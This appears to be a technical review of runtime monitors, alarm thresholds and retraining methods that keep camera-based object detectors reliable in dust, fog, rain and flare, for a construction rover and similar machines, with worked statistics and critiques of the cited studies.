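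The lens flare results on Waymo also show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of an oracle's safety. If the three categories occur in the 1:8:50 ratio that random sampling gave, the randomly trained oracle is right about 85% of the time and the Enlil oracle about 75%. The randomly trained oracle reaches 85% by classifying nearly every flare as harmless, and it recognises only 3.8% of the flares that endanger pedestrians. The Enlil oracle is the safer of the two, but it would raise an alarm for one harmless flare in five.

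### One category for many pictures

Both sets of categories describe an average over many pictures. Suppose engineers test the same raindrop on 100 pictures with one worker in each, and the detector finds 90 workers without the drop and 87 with it. The drop counts as having little impact. But if the three newly missed workers were all standing behind the drop, the detector may also miss a worker whom the rover meets in that part of its view. An oracle could predict the category correctly and still give no warning.

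In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) still predict an average, but in more detail. A detector gives each rectangle a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more people but also creates more false detections. Their monitor uses the detector's internal features to estimate recall, precision and false alarms at every threshold from a single picture.

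They trained it on 17 simulated degradations with YOLOv10-Nano, a much newer and smaller detector than RetinaNet. The predicted precision-recall curves were off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for a baseline that always predicted the same average curve. Combining 32 pictures taken under the same condition reduced the error to about 0.044, and using every available picture hardly reduced it further. A rover that receives many frames a second could average its predictions similarly, although successive frames look alike and would help less than independent pictures.

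The group also used the predictions to adjust the detector's threshold for each image. This raised the F-score, averaged over all conditions, from 0.641 to 0.660. The best fixed threshold for each condition, chosen using the test labels, would have given 0.662. The monitor therefore achieved nearly all the improvement available from adjusting the threshold, which was only about two points.

Other researchers try to predict whether the detector has missed something in the current frame instead of estimating an average. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) looks for missed people by comparing the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats a mismatch as a sign of failure. *TRIM* (2026) predicts misses by detectors that work on three-dimensional point clouds. Its monitor uses the detector's internal activity over several frames, and one version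 predicts misses a set number of frames ahead, which could give a vehicle time to brake.

A monitor that predicts whether a detector will miss any object can raise many alarms. If the detector finds 95% of objects and a street scene contains ten, it will miss at least one in about 40% of frames, assuming the misses are independent. Most of the missed objects might be distant parked cars. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* predicts only missed people, which makes an alarm more useful.

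The averaged category is still useful alongside predictions for single frames. Like the detector, a monitor that uses only the image cannot find a worker completely hidden by dust. It can still recognise that the dust is thick enough to hide people, which is what Enlil's categories represent. A rover could reasonably use both, slowing down in generally bad conditions and stopping when a monitor finds signs of a specific missed detection.

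### From simulated to real weather

An oracle trained on simulated dust can fail in real dust because real dust may look too different for the oracle to recognise. Even if the oracle estimates the density correctly, real dust of that density may affect the detector more than simulated dust did. Simulated fog can have a similar problem. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a simulator that applies an even haze to the whole image would overstate the danger to people nearby and understate it for people further away.

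Langford recommends Enlil only where this "reality gap" is insignificant, but these experiments give little evidence of whether it is. He showed the oracle two Waymo pictures with real raindrops on the lens, and in both it recognised the drop and predicted that the detector might miss something. Two successes, with no harmless drops for comparison, don't show how often the oracle is right.

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) also trains a monitor on simulated damage to KITTI images, but goes further. It covers twelve types of damage and uses distance estimates to make the fog more realistic. Aher reports that the monitor also works without retraining on DAWN, a collection of real traffic images taken in bad weather.

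The monitor estimates the severity sᵢ of each type of damage from 0 to 1 and combines them into a single health score:

H = (1 − s₁)^a₁ × (1 − s₂)^a₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^a₁₂

The exponents are larger for damage that Aher considers more dangerous. If nothing else is wrong, a lens obstruction of severity 0.3, with an exponent of 1.84, gives 0.7^1.84 = 0.52, which he classes as critical. Image compression of the same severity, with an exponent of 0.76, gives 0.7^0.76 = 0.76, which he classes as only degraded.

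Unlike Enlil's categories, this score does not describe any particular detector. One monitor can therefore serve several components, but a good score doesn't guarantee that the detector on this rover will work. Aher checked the score against the YOLOv8 detector. For the seven types of damage that made the detector fail, the warning came before the failure by an average of 0.47 units of severity. That margin measures image damage, not time, so if a dump truck throws up a thick cloud all at once, the warning and the failure could arrive in the same frame.

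Checking any of these monitors properly requires real pictures, and there are few. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that one well-known set, Foggy Driving, has only 101. If a set of that size showed 200 people and the detector found 80% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points either way, wider than the entire "degraded" category. Real pictures also lack a clear-weather version with the same people in the same places, so engineers can't measure the loss of recall by subtraction as they do in simulation. They could approximate that comparison on the construction site by placing mannequins at fixed positions and photographing them from a parked rover, before and during real dust.

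### Conditions outside the simulation

An Enlil oracle must assign every picture to one of its categories, which do not include "unknown". The oracle in the MoDALAS demonstration was prepared for rainfall, dust and lens flare. If mud splashes onto the lens, the oracle may detect none of these and report little impact, or it may misclassify the mud as dust and respond safely by chance. Engineers can add mud to the simulation if they think of it, but for conditions they haven't anticipated they need a different kind of monitor, such as out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that do not resemble the training data.

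Combinations of conditions are a milder form of the same problem. Langford tested each condition separately, but low sun and dust often occur together. Becker and colleagues tested their monitor on combinations absent from its training. The monitor had a lower mean error than a simpler method that picks the best match from a set of stored curves, and its advantage grew as conditions moved further from the training examples. The stored curves were more accurate at intermediate strengths of familiar conditions. Storing a few curves may therefore be enough for a site where dust is the only real hazard, while a monitor that predicts the curve directly is a better choice where several hazards mix.

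An oracle is also specific to one detector. After engineers retrain the detector, dust that used to degrade it may have little effect, or the reverse. The old oracle would still predict the previous detector's behaviour, so after every update engineers need to measure the contexts again and check or retrain the oracle.

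## Choosing a monitor and setting its alarm threshold

A behaviour oracle predicts how well a detector will work, but only in conditions that engineers have simulated. Other monitors estimate different quantities, and some need no simulated weather. After choosing a monitor, engineers must decide how high its score must rise before the rover reacts. This threshold can matter as much as the choice of monitor, since the same monitor can halt the rover every few seconds or hardly ever, depending on the threshold.

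### What the different monitors estimate

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. An operating-domain monitor checks whether the machine is working in the conditions it was designed for. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the network's internal activity or output for signs of a mistake.

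Researchers built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating-domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, and such rules are simple enough to verify and certify. The out-of-distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor records the values in the network's last layer during correct detections, encloses those values in boxes, and flags any new detection whose values fall outside the boxes.

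The group tested the last two on images with added fog, blur and noise. The operating-domain monitor could not have detected these changes because the position data stayed the same. The monitor that measures image properties can detect them, but it may also flag ordinary images. If each of its four checks rejects 1% of ordinary images, together they reject up to 4%, which at ten frames a second could mean a false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average.

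Several other methods estimate something closer to what the machine needs to know:

| Monitor | Quantity estimated | What engineers need to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detector | How unlike the training data the input is | Training data |
| Conformal detector | How rare such a strange input is in familiar conditions | Training data and a separate calibration set |
| Gaussian process | The likely error in a network's estimate | Inputs with known true values |
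| System-level assurance measure | The chance that the machine is within its limits | Recorded runs with true positions |
| Confidence composition | The chance that the assumptions behind a safety proof hold | A proof, and a monitor for each assumption |
| Behaviour oracle | The effect of a condition on the detector | Labelled pictures and a simulator |

An unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings the pole stayed up even though the motion became very unlike anything in training, so an alarm based on unfamiliarity would have stopped a working system.

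Familiar inputs can also cause failures. Langford's rover detector missed about one object in twenty in the environment it was trained in, and out-of-distribution detectors are not designed to flag such familiar images. Some researchers try to address this by using unfamiliarity scores to predict performance. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* describes a method by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues that predicts a network's loss from several of these scores, but argues that training directly on missed people is better suited to safety.

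### Calibrating an anomaly score

An unfamiliarity score of 0.30 means little until engineers know how often ordinary pictures score that high. Conformal anomaly detection compares the score with those of a calibration set, a collection of ordinary pictures kept out of training. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes several such monitors from Vanderbilt University. One uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly, so the rebuilding error serves as the strangeness score α. The p-value is the share of calibration pictures that are at least as strange:

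p = (number of calibration pictures with αᵢ ≥ α) / (number of calibration pictures)

Suppose ten calibration pictures score 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.35. A new picture that scores 0.17 has five calibration scores above it, so p = 5/10 = 0.5, which is ordinary. A dusty picture that scores 0.30 has only one above it, so p = 0.1. A score of 0.50 gives p = 0, but ten pictures are too few to show that ordinary pictures never score that high. A common variant therefore adds 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction, giving 0.55, 0.18 and 0.09 instead. With this variant, an alarm at p ≤ 0.01 needs at least 99 calibration pictures.

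If engineers use the variant and set the alarm at p ≤ 0.05, ordinary pictures will trigger it at most 5% of the time on average. This guarantee holds even if the autoencoder is poor, but it does not cover dusty pictures, and a poor autoencoder will miss more of them.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration pictures and the new one is equally likely. This holds for shuffled pictures from one collection but not for consecutive video frames. Suppose the rover parks in front of a bright yellow digger that gives p = 0.08. The next nine frames show the same digger and give about the same value, so the ten apparent warnings come from one unusual event.

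This matters because Koutsoukos combines several p-values into one number, called a martingale, which grows when many of them are small:

M = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1) × εp₂^(ε−1) × … × εp_N^(ε−1)) dε

Ten p-values of 0.5 combine to give about 0.2, and ten of 0.05 give about 2,100. The ten frames of the digger give about 127. If their p-values were independent, ordinary pictures would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time. But they are not independent, and the high value here comes from a single event with a probability of 8%.

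Koutsoukos acknowledges that frames are correlated and suggests that the monitor either generate several variations of one picture or use a short sliding window of frames. He argues that frames within the window are roughly exchangeable with each other if they arrive much faster than the scene changes. Even then, they are not exchangeable with calibration pictures from many different scenes, so the digger can still cause a false alarm. Variations of one picture have the same problem because they share whatever is unusual about it. Engineers should therefore set the alarm threshold using recorded drives rather than rely on the theoretical rate.

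Koutsoukos trained a monitor on aircraft and ground vehicles in Boeing's airport pictures and treated people as the unknown class. The monitor's area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, was about 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5. In a driving simulator, his monitors detected all 105 episodes in which black lines placed to mislead the controller caused a traffic infraction. He reports very few false alarms but gives no count.

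### Guarantees when conditions change

Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction, which does not need exchangeability. Their monitor predicts the vehicle's path over the next five time steps and calculates its safety margin, the STL robustness value described earlier. It then subtracts an allowance for prediction error and raises an alarm if the result is below zero. Once the true margin is known, the monitor checks whether the allowance was large enough and adjusts a significance level δₜ:

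δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. A lower δₜ produces a larger allowance. With the group's settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each error lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there is one error for every nine successes, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% regardless of the weather.

The 10% error rate holds only over the long run. Under the published bound, the error rate over T steps can exceed 10% by up to 21/T with these settings. A simulated run of 200 steps could therefore have errors in as many as 20.5% of them, and these could cluster just before a collision. The monitor also assumes perfect knowledge of where the obstacles are, which is reasonable for the walls of a mapped corridor but not for a worker the rover has lost sight of in dust.

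### The chance of staying near the centreline

DARPA's taxiing aircraft was a test case for monitors that estimate whether a system is meeting its requirement. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the cross-track error, which is the distance between the aircraft's nose wheel and the runway centreline. A conventional controller then uses this estimate to steer the aircraft.

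In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023, first presented in 2019), Asaadi, Denney and Pai predicted the network's error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an uncertainty, which grows as inputs move away from the training examples. They trained it on 600 samples from clear and overcast noon conditions in a flight simulator. On other samples from those conditions, 68% of the true errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%, so the model was somewhat overconfident about large errors. Its uncertainty rose noticeably in fog and at 6 p.m., so it could serve as an alarm for unfamiliar conditions.

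The predicted error can be converted into the chance of meeting a requirement. Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is 1.2 m from the centreline, the limit is 2 m, and the model predicts an average error of zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The limit is two standard deviations away, so the chance that the aircraft is beyond it is about 2%. If fog raises the standard deviation to 1 m, the chance rises to about 21%, even though the network's estimate has not changed.

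In a later study, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) estimated this chance for the whole aircraft. They replaced the Gaussian process, which needed a lot of computation for images, with 280 decision trees that estimate the true position from the picture. A dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence each other over time, combines the trees' estimate with the camera network's estimates, the aircraft's earlier position and a flag for unusual images. It gives the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline, now and over six further steps of 0.33 seconds. They chose this period of about two seconds based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit.

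The aircraft stops when the model gives at least a 30% chance that it is beyond the limit. The group compared this rule with using the camera network's estimate alone. They count a safe position as the "positive" case, so their specificity is the share of violations recognised:

| Camera network trained in | Tested in | Violations recognised, network alone | Violations recognised, assurance model | Safe positions recognised, network alone | Safe positions recognised, assurance model |
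|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

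The benefit is clearest in the overcast midday test, where the camera network detected almost none of the violations, while the model detected 99% of them but raised a false alarm for one in five safe positions. The perfect scores warrant more caution because all the tests took place in a simulator and the study does not report how many frames each score is based on. The decision trees also estimate position from the picture, so the comparison is partly between two position estimators.

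The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement, but it implies a particular balance of costs. If the only options are to stop or continue, stopping has the lower expected cost when the probability of a violation exceeds:

cost of a needless stop / (cost of a needless stop + cost of a missed violation)

A threshold of 30% is best if a missed violation is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless stop. That ratio may be reasonable for crossing a 2 m line on a wide runway. If hitting a worker is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the rover's threshold should be about 0.1%, and few monitors have enough test data to show that their probabilities are accurate at that level.

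A monitor that uses the same camera as the network can fail for the same reason. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, suggest that the taxiing system's monitor use the weather and time of day instead of camera images. Their toolkit, VerifAI, simulates many runs and labels short stretches of each by whether the aircraft strays too far soon afterwards. It then trains a monitor to predict the label. Engineers choose how far ahead the monitor predicts based on how much time a contingency plan needs. On a construction site, a similar monitor could use wind speed, a dust sensor and the positions of nearby trucks.

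### Combining several monitors

A safety proof usually depends on several assumptions, and one monitor can rarely check them all. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate monitor for each assumption, then calibrates and combines the monitors' confidence outputs. Calibration adjusts them so that, for example, an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where its monitor gives a confidence of 0.8.

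If safety requires both assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine the monitors' confidences is to multiply them. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.10 give a product of 0.095, while their average, 0.525, hides the low confidence in one assumption. The product is the exact probability that both assumptions hold only if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent.

Whether two components fail independently matters more when the system needs only one of them to work. If the camera and the lidar each have a 90% chance of working and fail independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one works. If they always fail together because the same dust blinds both, that chance is only 90%, so the risk of losing both is 10% instead of 1%.

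The group tested the method on two simulated systems. In one, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps. In the other, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline had to stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds, with a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit its turns. One of the underwater vehicle's monitors estimated whether its position and heading were in the region that the proof covers. The other checked whether the vehicle's recent movement matched the model used in the proof. The car's monitors were similar, but the first one checked the car's starting position and sensor noise.

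The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety over 2,002 car runs and 194 underwater runs. Calibration error is the average gap between a monitor's confidence and the share of cases that turned out safe.

| Monitor | Car, AUC | Car, calibration error | Underwater, AUC | Underwater, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
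| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Every combination ranked safe and unsafe cases better than either monitor alone, although for the underwater vehicle the product was only slightly better than the state monitor. The Bayesian combination did best for that vehicle, but it needs simultaneous recordings from both monitors. With the product, separate teams can develop and calibrate the monitors.

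Average results can hide dangerous overconfidence within particular confidence ranges. When the group sorted the product's outputs into ten such ranges, confidence in the worst one exceeded the actual share of safe cases by about 18 percentage points on both systems. Squaring the product removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but barely reduced it for the car. The group suggests using such a monitor as an early warning, not as the final check on safety.

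### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the rover's camera records 1,000 frames, and dust degrades the detector in 50 of them. The monitor has 90% sensitivity, meaning it raises an alarm in 90% of the degraded frames. It also has 90% specificity, so it raises no alarm in 90% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector degraded | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Detector working normally | 95 | 855 | 950 |
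| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, are true. The other 95 are false because the 10% error rate applies to 950 normal frames and only 50 degraded ones. On a very dusty site, where half the frames are degraded, 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. A monitor's test score is therefore a poor guide to what share of its alarms will be false in use, unless the test has about the same share of degraded frames as the site.

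Lowering the threshold would catch some of the five missed frames but add false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse. A better monitor can reduce both missed frames and false alarms. If specificity rose to 99% at the same sensitivity, false alarms would fall from 95 to about 10, and more than 80% of alarms would be true.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A cheaper way to reduce false alarms is to react only after several consecutive ones. The table uses the same monitor at ten frames a second and assumes that its errors in different frames are independent:

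| Consecutive alarms needed | Average time between false alarms | Average delay once dust arrives | Distance a drone covers in that time at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 0.11 s | 1.1 m |
| 3 | 1.9 minutes | 0.37 s | 3.7 m |
| 5 | 3.1 hours | 0.69 s | 6.9 m |

Requiring three alarms makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer and adds a delay of only a quarter of a second. A rover at 0.3 m/s moves about 8 cm in that time, so it can easily tolerate the delay. The drone travels 2.6 m in the same time, which adds to its stopping distance.

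Real results will be worse because errors in consecutive frames are not independent. A monitor that mistakes the yellow digger for dust will probably do so for as long as the digger is in view, so requiring five alarms would only delay the needless stop by half a second. Misses also cluster. Engineers should count false alarms and delays on continuous recordings, since shuffled frames would make the waiting rule look far better than it is.

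A fixed count also treats a barely positive frame the same as an extreme one. Koutsoukos uses a cumulative sum, which adds up the evidence over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Mₜ₋₁ − d)

The constant d keeps the sum near zero in ordinary conditions, and an alarm sounds when the sum passes a limit. With d = 1 and a limit of 10, four readings of M = 4 raise an alarm, as does a single reading of 100. This suits a site where haze sometimes builds up slowly and sometimes a truck throws up a thick cloud at once.

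### A procedure for choosing

1. Start with the hazard and the warning time it allows. If a direct measurement covers the hazard, such as position, wind speed or the age of the last lidar reading, use a simple rule. If the danger is a missed person, choose a monitor that predicts missed people. If it is an unknown condition, add an out-of-distribution detector.

2. Check what data is available. Ordinary pictures alone are enough for a conformal detector. An oracle also needs labels and a realistic simulator, and a system-level measure needs recorded runs with true positions. Confidence composition is worth considering only if there is a proof whose assumptions sensors can check.

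3. Measure the computing cost on the robot's own computer while the detector is running. Rules and brightness checks cost very little, and a box monitor reuses values that the network has already calculated. An autoencoder is a second network, and Koutsoukos reports that his monitors take about as long to run as the components they watch. A monitor that causes the detector to drop frames may do more harm than good.

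4. Compare the remaining candidates on the same recordings. Dario and colleagues measure the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the availability it costs. In the 1,000-frame example, these correspond to the 45 degraded frames caught, the 5 missed and the 95 false alarms. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) likewise penalises both missed errors and needless interventions. Lin and colleagues also measure how many steps before a violation the alarm comes, which the other two comparisons leave out and a moving robot needs. Their own monitor had the best recall in nearly all of their tests, but these involved simulated cars with perfectly known obstacles, so the ranking may not carry over to a camera in dust.

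5. Set the longest acceptable delay first, then choose the number of consecutive alarms and the threshold that give the fewest false alarms within it. Use recordings from some days to choose these values and from other days to check them. If false alarms are still too frequent, a longer wait would break the delay limit, so the rover needs a better monitor or a milder response. It could slow down at a low threshold and stop only at a higher one, which makes each false alarm less costly.

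## Preparing replacement models for difficult conditions

A monitor cannot improve the detector's performance. If dust hangs over the construction site all afternoon, a rover that can only slow down or stop will get little done, even if every alarm is correct. Langford therefore adds robustified models. Each is a version of the detector retrained for one difficult condition, which the rover can use in place of the default. A tool called Enki finds the training examples for them.

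### How Enki works

Like Enlil, Enki uses novelty search and needs software that draws a condition onto ordinary pictures. Enki compares contexts only by their effects on the network, whereas Enlil also compares their settings. Enki can therefore keep two raindrops that look almost the same if the network reacts to them differently.

1. Engineers list the condition's settings and their ranges, and Enki creates ten random contexts.
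2. Enki applies each context to a sample of the training pictures and runs the network on them.
3. It describes the network's behaviour as a list of numbers from 0 to 1. These are the F-score for each class, the share of neurons (the network's small computing units) that activated, and an activation pattern, with a 1 for each neuron whose output rose above zero and a 0 for each of the others.
4. It adds the contexts with the most unusual behaviour to an archive of up to 50, then combines and slightly changes the settings to make new contexts. Langford ran this for 50 generations.
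5. A new network with the same structure trains from the beginning. In each pass through the training pictures, the software alters about half of them, using contexts from the archive.

The novelty score is again the average distance to the nearest neighbours in the archive. For two activation patterns, the distance is the square root of the number of positions where they differ. Suppose a network has only six neurons and the archive holds raindrops A and B:

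| Raindrop | Activation pattern | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (archived) | 1 1 0 0 1 0 | – | 1 |
| B (archived) | 1 1 0 1 1 0 | 1 | – |
| C (new) | 0 1 1 0 1 1 | √3 = 1.73 | √4 = 2 |

With two neighbours, C's novelty is (1.73 + 2) / 2 = 1.87. Another raindrop that produced exactly A's pattern would score (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, even if it looked very different, so Enki would rank C higher.

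Real networks have many thousands of neurons, so the activation pattern will determine almost all of the distance between two contexts unless engineers reweight the list. If two contexts differ in 400 neurons, the pattern alone contributes a distance of 20, while ten F-scores that all changed from 0 to 1 would contribute only 3.2. Enki also adds up each neuron's output over the whole sample, so one picture is enough to make a neuron count as active, and a large sample could turn nearly every entry in the pattern into a 1.

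In one run, the final archive contained mostly large raindrops near the centre of the image. Even engineers who don't trust simulated rain can use this result to decide where to put real drops on the lens.

Langford advises leaving out any training picture in which the drop completely hides the object, because training on it would reward the network for reporting an object that isn't visible. His printed code reverses the setting for the share of altered pictures, so a value of 0.9 would alter only 10% of them. The mistake makes no difference at 0.5, the value he used.

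### The CIFAR-10 and KITTI experiments

Langford tried Enki on two networks. The first was a ResNet-20 that sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes and got 91% of its test pictures right. The second was the KITTI detector described earlier, which had a recall of 88%. He reduced the images' brightness, reduced their contrast, added a raindrop, or did all three. For comparison, he also chose contexts at random and with DeepTest, an earlier method designed to activate as many neurons as possible.

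He first tested the original networks on pictures altered by each method. The table shows how many percentage points lower they scored on Enki's pictures than on the others:

| Condition | CIFAR-10 accuracy, against random | CIFAR-10 accuracy, against DeepTest | KITTI recall, against random | KITTI recall, against DeepTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 52.8 | 50.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Contrast | 48.4 | 44.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
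| Raindrop | 17.9 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| All three | 37.9 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

All 16 comparisons were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01 in paired t-tests). DeepTest did badly on brightness and contrast because darker and greyer pictures activate fewer neurons, so searching for pictures that activate the most neurons leads to the easy ones. Enki's contexts are harder but not more likely to occur, so the scores don't measure how often a detector would fail on a real site.

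Langford then retrained both networks. On altered pictures, accuracy and recall rose whether the retraining contexts came from Enki or from random sampling. His significance tests use another measure, which he calls robustness. For each picture, it is 1 divided by the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the network's outputs on the original and altered versions. If the worst raindrop produces a divergence of 0.5, the picture scores 2, and if it produces only 0.2, the picture scores 5. These are the average gains from retraining with Enki:

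| Condition | CIFAR-10, against original network | CIFAR-10, against random retraining | KITTI, against original network | KITTI, against random retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4.70 | 0.96 | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| Contrast | 4.99 | 1.68 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| Raindrop | 2.93 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 2.38 |
| All three | 2.67 | 0.45 | 5.76 | 1.51 |

Langford reports all of these gains as significant (p ≤ 0.05), but the metric measures consistency, not correctness. A detector that misses the worker in both the clean and the dusty picture can get an excellent score. The KITTI raindrop row also seems inconsistent with the text. If Enki's network beat the original by 1.19 and the randomly retrained one by 2.38, random retraining must have made the network less robust, but Langford reports that it helped.

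The KITTI results also seem to rest on very few trials. In a paired t-test, t = μ√n / σ, where μ is the mean difference, σ its standard deviation and n the number of pairs, so n = (tσ / μ)². For raindrops against the original KITTI network, n is (7.02 × 0.24 / 1.19)², or about 2. The text specifies at least ten trials, but the same calculation gives between two and five for the eight KITTI comparisons, with only two for five of them, and about five to seven for the CIFAR-10 comparisons. The experiments therefore give reasonable evidence that retraining on altered pictures helps, but only weak evidence that Enki's contexts are better than random ones for an object detector.

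They also used simulated conditions throughout. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared the performance of many segmentation networks, which label every pixel, in simulated and real conditions. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between simulated brightness changes and real night. The model that does best in simulated fog may therefore not be the best one in real fog. The paper's brightness effect differs from Enki's, but the same caution applies to Enki.

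### Separate models or one general model

Langford's design leaves the default model unchanged and adds a separate model for each condition, although engineers could also use Enki's pictures to train a single detector for all conditions. With separate models, the detector that the rover uses in clear weather is unaffected if the simulated rain is unrealistic. Engineers can also update the rain model without changing the others.

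A default model left unchanged also keeps its weaknesses. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime pictures and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night. The largest drop in performance was 62.9%, at night. The clear and difficult pictures came from different collections, so part of the drop may have causes other than weather or darkness. Still, a system that keeps such a default depends heavily on switching to another model in time.

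The best recent evidence for specialising comes from Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AW-MoE*. They found that tuning a detector for one kind of weather improved it there but made it worse elsewhere. Their system has a shared first stage and seven branches, one for each kind of weather, and a small network chooses the branch from the camera image. It detects cars with lidar and radar. They measured average precision (AP), which summarises precision across all levels of recall, on real recordings:

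| System | AP, all weather | AP, fog |
|---|---|---|
| Single general detector | 78.0 | 88.6 |
| Seven branches, weather recognised from camera images | 83.9 | 95.3 |
| Seven branches, weather recognised from lidar and radar data | 52.8 | 11.4 |

Specialising helped only when the system chose the right branch. The camera-based classifier was right 99% of the time. The other was right 71% of the time and recognised only about half of the foggy scenes, and with it the specialised system did far worse than the general detector. Some of the gain in the second row may come from the group's changes to training-data augmentation rather than specialising.

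The branches also had to start from a model trained on all weather. When the group skipped that step, AP fell to 74.9, below the general detector, probably because some kinds of weather had too few examples. Storage was a smaller problem, since the number of parameters rose from 60 million to 143 million, while seven complete detectors would need about 418 million. Only one branch runs at a time, so the speed fell only from 13.9 to 12.4 frames a second.

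Setting a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather takes fewer resources than preparing separate models, but it gave no clear benefit in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. The error cost was between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold.

An ordinary monitor can cancel out the benefit of a good replacement. Suppose the default finds 95% of workers in clear air and 70% in dust, and a dust model finds 88% and 85%. Take the earlier example of 1,000 frames, 50 of them dusty, and put one worker in each frame:

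| Arrangement | Missed in clear air | Missed in dust | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 47.5 | 15.0 | 62.5 |
| Dust model only | 114.0 | 7.5 | 121.5 |
| Switching, 90% sensitivity and specificity | 54.2 | 8.3 | 62.4 |
| Switching, 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity | 48.2 | 8.3 | 56.4 |
| Perfect switching | 47.5 | 7.5 | 55.0 |

With the 90% monitor, switching saves almost no one overall, because the 95 false alarms cause a switch to the weaker model on clear frames. At 99% specificity, switching provides most of the possible benefit.

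Combined conditions are harder to handle with separate models. Five conditions need five models, but they can occur in 26 combinations of two or more. In rain at night, the rover has a rain model that may never have trained on dark pictures and a night model that may never have trained on rain. Enki can train on combinations, as the "all three" rows show, but preparing and testing 26 extra models is impractical. *AW-MoE* tested running the two most likely branches when the weather was ambiguous. This raised AP only from 77.0 to 77.3, but from 53.3 to 55.8 under a stricter rule for how closely the boxes must match.

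A reasonable compromise is to keep the default model for clear weather and train one general model for all other conditions. The approved default stays unchanged, the monitor no longer has to tell dust from rain, and the general model can be trained on combinations of conditions. A separate dust model is worth adding only if it clearly outperforms the general model in real dust and the monitor recognises dust reliably.

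### Adapting the detector during operation

Test-time adaptation lets the network keep learning in the new conditions, so models don't have to be prepared in advance. In *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the deployed network uses its own detections as labels for each new foggy picture. A copy of the network then trains on a distorted version of the picture using those labels, and the deployed network's weights move 0.1% of the way towards the copy's.

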